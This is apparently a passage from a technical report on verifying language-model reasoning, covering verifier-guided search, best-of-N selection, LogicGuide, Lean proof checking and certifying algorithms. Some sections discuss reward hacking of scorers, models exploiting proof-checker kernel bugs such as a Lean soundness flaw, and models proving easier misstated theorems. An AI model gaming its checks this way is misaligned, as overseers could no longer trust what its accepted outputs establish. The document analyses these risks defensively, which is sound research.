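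Warning the models not to solve the problem first reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had much more success when they hid the values from the model writing the program. They replaced names, times and places with labels such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. For 47 × 36, the model would see only A × B, so it couldn't work out the answer in advance and would have to write something like `print(A * B)`.

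Hiding the values cut the tokens used for solving by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning became 31% shorter, but Qwen's became 54% longer, partly because it considered possible problems with values it couldn't see, such as a meeting that ends at midnight. A model can still misread the problem or leave out a constraint. The method also needs problems whose values can be separated from their structure, so Amonkar and colleagues tried it only on calendar scheduling and meeting planning.

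## What does checking the reasoning during generation add?

Hiding a problem's values stops a model from working out the answer in advance, but few problems allow this. A developer can instead let the model write freely and have a checker reject bad text before anyone uses it. This approach is usually called verifier-guided decoding. The checker may compare finished solutions or score partial ones after every step. In the strictest version, a logic program determines which steps the model can write.

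### Choosing among finished solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem. A second network, trained only on whether final answers were right, scored the solutions, and the program returned the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N selection, helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

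Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 40% of a model's solutions are correct, then out of 1,000 solutions the checker accepts 380 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted solutions are correct. If only 2% are correct, it accepts 19 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted solutions are correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what more sampling does in this situation. Let *a* be the chance that a solution is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that the checker accepts it at all. If the program picks at random among the accepted solutions, and gives no answer when there are none, then after *N* independent samples

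P(right answer) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

For the checker above, this gives:

| Samples | 40% correct: right answer released | 40% correct: at least one sample right | 2% correct: right answer released | 2% correct: at least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% | 40.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 87.0% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 86.4% | over 99.9% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| 64 | 86.4% | over 99.9% | 16.2% | 72.6% |

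The success rate can never exceed *a*/*s*, however many solutions the model writes. With a single sample, the checker slightly lowers the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct solution and has no other to use. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind in agents that repair software, where filtering single attempts cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

A model's average accuracy can hide how rarely it solves the hardest problems. Llama-3-8B solved competition problems 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128. Most of the solutions to those 44 that an imperfect checker accepts will be wrong, so the checker's approval is least reliable on the hardest problems.

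Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models' judgments of 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems, and a third of the answers fooled at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one made almost no difference on these problems, though it raised success by up to 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had models score their own solutions repeatedly. Averaging the scores removed random errors, but when a model consistently preferred a wrong solution, averaging made that preference steadier. When Gemini 3.1 Pro selected from eight attempts at each command-line task, its success rate levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved.

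A checker's error rates also depend on which model's work it checks. Iyengar found that the original tests for a set of programming problems passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Developers therefore have to measure a checker's error rates again whenever the model changes. If the checker gives scores, they can require a higher score to pass the stronger model's work, but they can't make this adjustment with a fixed set of tests.

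### When more samples make the answer worse

As the number of samples grows, accuracy levels off if the program picks at random among accepted solutions. It can fall if the program picks the highest-scoring one, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the scorer rates above every correct one. Suppose one solution in a thousand is wrong in this way. The chance of drawing at least one is about 1% with 10 samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, and the program picks one whenever any appear.

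Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then fell. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a steeper fall with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On grade-school problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 solutions. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

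The scorer in that experiment had learned people's general preferences, so one trained on mathematics might have stayed reliable with more solutions to choose from. To address the problem, Yu, Wu and Block lowered the scores of solutions unlike those the model typically writes. With this penalty, accuracy on grade-school problems was still 81.1% at 512 solutions. But choosing the most typical solution without using the scorer gave 80.3%, so the scorer added very little.

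*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But the fall needn't come within a practical number of samples. Iyengar reports 86–93% accuracy on competition problems when a program chose, from 4 to 64 solutions, the one with the highest combined score from several checkers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that when wrong answers do harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

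### Searching step by step

Best-of-N wastes computation on solutions that went wrong in the second line. Step-level search drops them at that point and spends the computation on better ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a simple version that generates *K* candidates per round and keeps *b* of them:

```
paths = b copies of the question
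while some path has no final answer:
    candidates = []
    for path in paths:
        if path has a final answer:
            add path to candidates
        else:
            repeat K/b times:
                add (path + a newly sampled step) to candidates
    score every candidate
    paths = the b candidates with the highest scores
return the answer of the highest-scoring path
```

With *K* = 8 and *b* = 2, the search might begin with two paths that both contain "47 × 30 = 1,410". The model writes four next steps for each. If five of the eight steps contain "47 × 6 = 282" and three contain "47 × 6 = 272", a good scorer keeps two of the five, so no later step builds on 272.

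A bad scorer can also drop every path that would have led to the right answer. Yu, Li and Wang compared this search with plain repeated sampling on models with 7 billion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. On grade-school problems, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method finished one solution, but about 5 points behind when each finished 32. On competition problems, it was almost 30 points behind at 32 solutions. This measure favours repeated sampling, because in practice that method would still have to pick one of its 32 answers. But when the researchers traced the failures of a related search, they found that at least 77% happened because the search discarded every promising path it had generated.

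Comparisons that count only the final answer show little difference between checking steps during generation and ranking finished solutions. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), best-of-64 selection solved 65.8% of 500 competition problems and step-level search solved 66.4%, a difference of three problems. Adding a penalty against over-optimising the scores raised the search's result to 70.2%. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search had no advantage over best-of-N despite generating considerably more tokens, and that the scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes one experiment in which tree search beat simple ranking only when the scorer was at least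 90% accurate.

Another difficulty is that models that reason at length tend to outline a whole solution in unstructured text before they write it up. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) says this makes any step-level search hard to apply.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, got around this by treating each blank line as the end of a step. Their program runs up to 256 attempts at once. After a long warm-up, it regularly stops the 16 lowest-scoring attempts and starts 16 new continuations from the best ones. It then chooses an answer by a vote weighted by score. In all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, this beat an ordinary majority vote over 256 attempts while using 20–69% fewer tokens. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one competition, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 65.0%. The search also finished more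 than twice as fast, because 256 long attempts overfill the processor's memory and have to queue.

This search is efficient, but it doesn't check the stated reasoning. The scorer is a small network that takes the model's internal state at the end of each step as input, rather than the text. It favours attempts whose activations indicate that they are likely to succeed, whether or not the written steps justify the result.

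### Accuracy for the same computation

A majority vote needs no checker, so any computation spent on checking could have gone into more solutions to vote on. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off for checkers that reason in writing before they give a verdict. If a program generates *S* solutions, checks each one *V* times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, then

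cost = *S* × (1 + λ*V*)

If one check takes twice as much computation as one solution (λ = 2), generating four solutions and checking each 32 times takes as much computation as generating 260 unchecked solutions. On competition problems, a checker of this kind needed 8 times the computation to match majority voting and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8%.

A scorer that gives its verdict in a single forward pass is far cheaper. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to judge solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model. With 32 solutions to each problem, it produced these results:

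| Selection | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution, no selection | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, scoring the solutions added 2% to the compute used to write them, whereas one pass with a reasoning checker would have added about 155%. Using the scorer alone to choose answers on AIME worked worse than a vote, but combining the two improved the result. The scorer was given only the solution that the model wrote after its long reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

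Voting also makes the answer depend less on any one solution. If 20 of 32 solutions to 47 × 36 end in 1,692, the program returns 1,692 because it got the most votes. A user who reads one of those 20 solutions sees reasoning that agrees with the answer, but that solution contributed only one vote, and the program would have returned 1,692 without it.

The computation could also go into one longer chain of reasoning, but the evidence conflicts on whether this works better than generating independent solutions. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent solutions did better than answering repeatedly with earlier answers visible, when each method produced the same number of solutions. Models given their previous answers produced much less reasoning for the next one and often repeated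 an earlier answer. But *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that sequential reasoning did better in 43 of 45 comparisons at equal computation.

Differences in how the studies counted compute probably explain part of this. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, and the later sequential ones were short, so they took little compute. The largest gap in *The Sequential Edge*, 76.7% against 30.0% on AIME 2025, comes from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.7% on the same competition by majority vote, with many more and much longer attempts, so the 30.0% voting score is weak evidence of what voting can do without a tight budget.

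The methods also differ in how long a user waits. A program can generate independent solutions in parallel, but the user sees nothing until the last one is ready and the program has chosen one. A step-level search has to pause for scoring before continuing. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) says that the structure of tree search limits how much of it can run in parallel. It identifies the amount of computation and the quality of scorers as the two main bottlenecks, and notes that automatic methods for training step scorers still work only in narrow domains such as mathematics.

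### Allowing only the steps that follow

A logic program can list exactly which steps follow from a set of premises, whereas a scorer can be wrong about a step. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogicGuide, a system that uses such a program. The model first restates the problem's premises in a formal notation. Whenever it opens a block marked as an inference, a theorem-proving program called Peano lists every statement that it can derive in one step, and the model must write one of them. The model then puts the step into ordinary English and continues.

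At each token, the decoding program enforces the restriction by setting the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero and dividing the rest by their total. Suppose the premises are that Sam is a snake, that every snake is a sheep and that every snake is small. The model might give "Sam is a reptile" a probability of 0.7, "Sam is small" 0.2 and "Sam is a sheep" 0.1. No premise mentions reptiles, so the probabilities become 0, 2/3 and 1/3.

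With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 went from chance to about 80% on a set of true-or-false logic problems, and were almost perfect on another set that included deliberately false premises like those above. LLaMA 13B, a weaker model, did worse with the guide on the first set because it translated premises inconsistently, for example by using two names for the same relation.

In 1.6% of solutions, a model formally derived a wrong answer even though every step was valid, usually because it had dropped a "not" when translating a premise. More often, a bad translation left nothing useful to derive. When the models ran out of inferences, they said 78% of the time that they couldn't reach a conclusion, although nobody had shown them how to abstain. A model could also keep making valid inferences without getting closer to the goal.

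The guide doesn't control the text outside its blocks. In one run, GPT-3.5 formally derived that Sam, a snake, was a sheep, then wrote that this contradicted Sam being a snake and gave up. Other runs ended in a guess after a few valid steps. The final answer therefore may not follow from the derivation, even when every step is sound.

The model must write each premise and each step twice, which uses more tokens, but the narrow range of tasks is a greater limitation. Poesia and colleagues tested the guide only on tasks whose premises translate easily into logic, and they say ordinary language is often too ambiguous to translate this way.

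Later work on restricted decoding has focused more on programs and output formats than on chains of inference. *ChopChop* (2025) restricts what an output can mean by checking whether the text so far can still grow into a valid solution. If the check never rejects text that could still become valid, it makes no valid solution less likely. *CRANE* (2025) proves that a strict output grammar can reduce what a model is able to compute, and adds rules that leave room for reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lifts all restrictions until the reasoning is complete, because a rigid format can reject sound reasoning for a trivial violation. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that restricting only the answer, with the reasoning held fixed, generally improves the answer. The last three approaches protect accuracy by leaving the reasoning unchecked, whereas LogicGuide was designed to control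 it.

### Same network, different text

Rejecting a text doesn't change the network that wrote it. A checker, like a step score, gives the same result whether the model got 1,692 from the written sum or computed it silently and wrote the same lines. If the model does each in half of its runs, half of the released texts will come from each. Checking therefore makes valid text more common, but it doesn't make any answer depend on its text.

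Step-level search intervenes earlier, so later steps can build only on the steps the scorer kept. Replacing 272 with 282 also corrects the answer if the model uses its written steps. But if the network has already determined its answer, the search improves the written steps without changing the answer.

LogicGuide guarantees valid steps, but only within its formal language and from premises the model translated itself. The model still selects among the permitted inferences, and it may select ones that lead to an answer it was already likely to give, as the selector in Creswell and Shanahan's system could.

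Developers can train the model on reasoning that passes the check. Poesia and colleagues did this with LLaMA 13B, using its own solutions to logic problems. Training on every unguided solution that reached the right answer brought no meaningful improvement, because guesses are often right on true-or-false questions. Training only on solutions with a certified derivation raised accuracy to as much as 86%. After similar training, GPT-3.5 improved from 52.5% to 65% on logical reasoning questions from real exams. It never invoked the guide on those questions, so no program certified its steps.

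## What does a machine-checked proof establish about an answer?

LogicGuide certified only short derivations in a simple logical language, and a model could still give a final answer that didn't follow from them. A proof assistant extends the same kind of checking to most of mathematics and certifies the claim itself. Lean is mathematicians' favourite proof assistant, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft in 2013. Its users have since built Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can use in a new proof.

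### How Lean checks a proof

This Lean file proves that 47 × 36 is 1,692:

```
theorem tens : 47 * 30 = 1410 := rfl
theorem ones : 47 * 6 = 282 := rfl

theorem total : 47 * 36 = 1692 :=
  calc 47 * 36 = 47 * 30 + 47 * 6 := Nat.mul_add 47 30 6
    _ = 1410 + 282 := by rw [tens, ones]
    _ = 1692 := rfl
```

In each theorem, the statement is between the colon and the first `:=`, and the proof follows. `rfl` stands for the claim that both sides compute to the same thing. `Nat.mul_add` is a library theorem that *a* × (*b* + *c*) = *a* × *b* + *a* × *c*. `rw` replaces the two products with the values from the first two theorems.

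Commands such as `rw` are programs that construct a more detailed proof, and the more powerful ones search for that proof. Nobody has to trust them, because they pass their result to the kernel, a small program that checks every inference against the rules of Lean's logic. Here the kernel confirms that 47 × 30 computes to 1410, that the library theorem applies to these numbers, and that each line leads to the next. The kernel rejects the second theorem if a model writes 272 instead of 282, and no proof of the last theorem will pass if it gives 1682.

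The statement to be proved includes the answer, 1,692, so a model needs an answer before it can start the proof. It might have multiplied in its chain of thought, multiplied silently or copied the number from a note. In each case, Lean accepts the answer only if the proof is valid. A developer who released only answers with an accepted proof would therefore block a copied 1,682, no matter how strongly the note influenced the model.

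Lean can also list exactly which earlier theorems a proof uses. With a chain of thought, researchers have to delete sentences and rerun the model to estimate which ones the answer depends on. But Lean's list describes only one proof of a theorem. Lean would accept `rfl` as the whole proof of `total`, so the theorem doesn't need the two partial products even though this proof uses them.

### Training models to write proofs

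The kernel's result can serve as an outcome reward, with 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. The training program moves to harder statements as the model improves. One bad inference makes a proof fail, so this reward also acts as process supervision for the formal text. It doesn't score any informal reasoning the model writes before the proof.

This method learns little from hard theorems. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 98% of groups of 16 contain no accepted proof, and every advantage in those groups is zero. Developers have dealt with this through search and subgoals. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched over individual proof steps. After each step, Lean reports what remains to be proved, so the program can try several continuations and drop those that fail. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International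 Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and some of the solutions took days of computation.

In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open system from 2025, a large model wrote a proof outline that left subgoals unproved, a smaller model tried to prove each subgoal separately, and a program joined the pieces. For `total`, the outline would be the three lines of the calculation with `sorry` in place of each justification. Lean accepts an unfinished proof containing `sorry`, but gives a warning.

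The strongest systems of 2026 use general models in large teams. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, the agents made quick progress at first but lost track of the project as it grew. Excluding boilerplate, code from this stage makes up only about 7% of the finished proof.

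The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorems and their dependencies. Agents can see which theorems have proofs and which are ready to attempt. The platform stores statements separately from proofs and attaches a description in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse one another's results. The agents proved more than 30,000 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them.

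Two months later, Anthropic repeated this with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, using 1,000 agents, general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model took 30 hours on the theorem.

### Three large proofs

| Theorem | Lines of formal proof | Time to formalise | Source of the argument |
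|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, by people | 500,000 | about 20 work-years | published proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | published proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | published proofs, with corrections |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million, later 76,000 | – | new |

For Fermat's theorem, Claude translated an argument that mathematicians already accepted. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, identifies the argument as a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original proof. Checking the proof in Lean therefore added little to anyone's confidence in the theorem.

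It added more for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version, written by dozens of AI agents under its staff's direction. Most of the errors they found in the articles were small, such as misprints in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Expert readers had accepted its published proof, but *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the proof was wrong, though the theorem is true. Axiom's version proves it by another route.

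The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. It had no accepted proof when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted an exported copy.

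Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran a checker independent of Lean's own on all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends, and that it found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it after five hours.

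None of these people had to follow the argument or trust Claude, Anthropic or Alpöge. Unlike a reward model, the kernel applies the same rules to a proof by a student, a language model or someone trying to cheat.

### Does the statement say what was meant?

Lean certifies the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the original sentence. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In words, the statement is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to be well formed. People would discover the mistake when every attempt at a proof failed.

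A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel can then accept a proof of the wrong statement. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. A model asked to prove something about differences might prove a version that is true only because of this convention. If the model also writes the statement, training it on whether the kernel accepts its proof does not reward it for choosing the harder, intended statement.

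The Riemann proof is well protected against this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the proof. Experts had also vetted the statement, and it rests on definitions that many other theorems use.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to confirm because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including most of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena reports that nobody is yet known to have checked these definitions carefully, and says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence because if a definition described the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list,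 and the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition that was too broad would let in groups it shouldn't and only make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) come with files that don't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, so the 13% isn't an error rate for translation. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would have been misled about what had been checked.

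In an early test, Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that a language model translated only about a quarter of competition problems perfectly (*Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, 2022). Current models do far better, but no single error rate covers them, because the difficulty depends on which definitions the library already has. When Mathlib has all of them, a Lean expert can usually check a statement at a glance. But a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, first needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

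Proof checking also doesn't measure this error. Compiling shows that a translation is grammatical, and an accepted proof shows that the translated statement is true. Neither shows whether the translation matches the original sentence, so a person or another model has to compare the two.

### Added axioms and faulty checkers

A proof can rest on assumptions its author has added. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, and that axiom could be the Riemann hypothesis itself. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, so added axioms are easy to detect. For the Riemann proof, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof matched the official copies byte for byte. An altered definition in the library could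 otherwise have changed the theorem's meaning without changing its wording.

Bugs in the kernel are harder to rule out. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to the way Lean handled user-defined types. In some nested definitions, an unused part disappeared before the kernel checked it. Kumar's file had a malformed expression in that part and used it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

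The file also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did inspect the missing part, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that also let the malformed expression through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt independent checkers, and wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Using two checkers helps, but less than it would if errors were accidental, because a capable model can search for a proof that exploits a bug in each.

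Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with proofs. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts is true in a standard model of set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the assurance partly circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if this proof happened to exploit it. A compiler could also introduce errors when it turns con-leche into machine code, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust.

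Errors outside the kernel can also mislead. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings, which made a nonsensical proof appear with check marks. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. It didn't endanger the Riemann result, because several of the checkers that accepted the exported copy are separate programs written in other languages.

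Training that rewards a model for any proof Lean accepts could teach it to exploit such bugs. So far this is a theoretical worry. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being told to.

### A proof is not a record of its discovery

Alpöge wrote a short account of how he and Claude found the proof. He knew of a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Part of the proof chains together a series of transformations, and Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of the number of terms being studied. The Lean files contain that chain and a proof that it works, but not the reason Claude tried it.

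Even the logic is hard to read at this scale. Alpöge says writing the argument out in full would be routine, but the result would be huge and unreadable. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for number theorists with the help of three AI systems. After two days, the guide was 265 pages long and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it didn't prove. All 17 million lines were open to inspection at the time. Contrary to the usual order, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before any of them could explain why.

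The finished text is also a small part of the computation. Claude's agents produced about 6 billion tokens while they worked on Fermat's theorem. Assuming roughly 15 tokens per line, the 13 million lines come to about 200 million tokens, or 3% of the total. The rest were plans, failed attempts and messages.

This hardly matters for a theorem, but it does when people treat the proof as evidence about the model. Suppose a company asks a model to design a control system and prove that it meets a safety specification. An accepted proof rules out every failure the specification covers. It doesn't show why the model chose this design over others that also satisfy the specification, and the model could have had a reason the company wouldn't like.

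### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Most answers aren't theorems, so researchers have tried to check ordinary chains of thought by translating them. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this one step at a time. A language model turns each sentence of the reasoning into a formula. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether

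earlier steps and premises, plus the negation of the new step

have any solution. If they have none, the new step follows.

Suppose a model reasons, "The patient takes warfarin, so she should avoid aspirin." The formula for the second half doesn't follow from the formula for the first. The language model has to supply the missing premises, such as "aspirin raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" and "patients should avoid drugs that raise their risk of bleeding". It may draw on the source text or on common knowledge. With these premises the step follows, and a reader can see which assumptions the step depends on.

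A machine-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. If the language model can add any premise a step needs, it can make almost any step valid, so another model has to judge whether each premise is acceptable. That judgment is no more reliable than an ordinary step score. Still, the proof lets a doctor disagree with a specific sentence instead of the whole answer.

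Feng and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions. Fewer than half of the chains of thought passed even on the puzzles, and far fewer did on the other two sets. Some failed because the reasoning was bad and others because the method produced no adequate translation, so a failure is hard to interpret. Final answers were right more often when the chain of thought passed, so a pass is useful evidence about the answer. The researchers also had models revise their reasoning in response to the verdicts, and separately used the verdicts as a training signal. Both made valid steps more common.

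Like a step score, a pass from the solver doesn't show that the answer came from the reasoning. The solver also checks only a translation of the reasoning. With Lean, the user relies on the formal text itself, but here the user relies on the original sentences, so a "not" lost in translation could make a bad step pass.

### What formal proof costs

Formalising a proof takes far less labour than it used to. Two decades ago, one large proof could occupy a research group for years. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, now gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers. The largest projects are still expensive. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the 6 billion tokens for Fermat's theorem would cost $240,000, not counting the text the agents had to read.

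Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, but it can still require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic sent the Fermat proof to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One recent Lean project exceeds 50 million lines, and some mathematicians have proposed libraries of more than a billion, a size that de Moura says the independent checkers can't yet handle. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

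Much of this bulk seems avoidable, since the second version of the Riemann proof is more than 200 times shorter and proves the same five theorems. Generated proofs are long partly because the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, not how long it is.

Informal proof still covers more fields than formal proof, because one language model can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and another can grade it, even where Mathlib lacks the definitions. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code. Three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error that would have stopped a formal proof from compiling. Outside mathematics and software, the main obstacle to formal proof is the lack of exact definitions, which better provers won't fix. Lean can confirm that a treatment follows from formal premises about a patient, but someone who has examined her still has to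 provide those premises.

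## Can a model supply a certificate with each answer?

Lean can check a proof of almost any theorem, but its proofs are long because they spell out every inference in one general logic. Many questions allow a much shorter proof, in a format made for that kind of question. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) counts more than a hundred programs that return such a proof, called a certificate or witness, with each answer. A simple checker then takes the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects, so the user has to trust only the checker.

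### Two small certificates

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. It is two-colourable if someone can paint every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. When a program says a graph is two-colourable, its certificate is the colouring, and the checker confirms that each line joins points of different colours. When the program says a graph is not two-colourable, its certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate along a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

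To find these certificates, the program paints one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and notes which neighbour determined each point's colour. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program follows its notes back from both points, and the two paths and the line together contain an odd loop. A user only needs to see that an odd loop rules out a two-colouring. They don't need to know how the program found the loop, or that every graph without a two-colouring has one.

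The greatest common divisor of 54 and 24 is 6, and the certificate is the pair of numbers 1 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 54 and 24, and that

54 × 1 + 24 × (−2) = 6

The equation rules out a larger common divisor because any number that divides both 54 and 24 also divides the left side, and so divides 6. A program that wrongly answered 3 could not produce a certificate, since every sum of multiples of 54 and 24 is a multiple of 6.

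Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted certificates after a bug in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs decided whether a graph could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the code had a mistake that took them days to find. The later version gives a certificate for either answer. The program has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130.

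### Certificates that no solution exists

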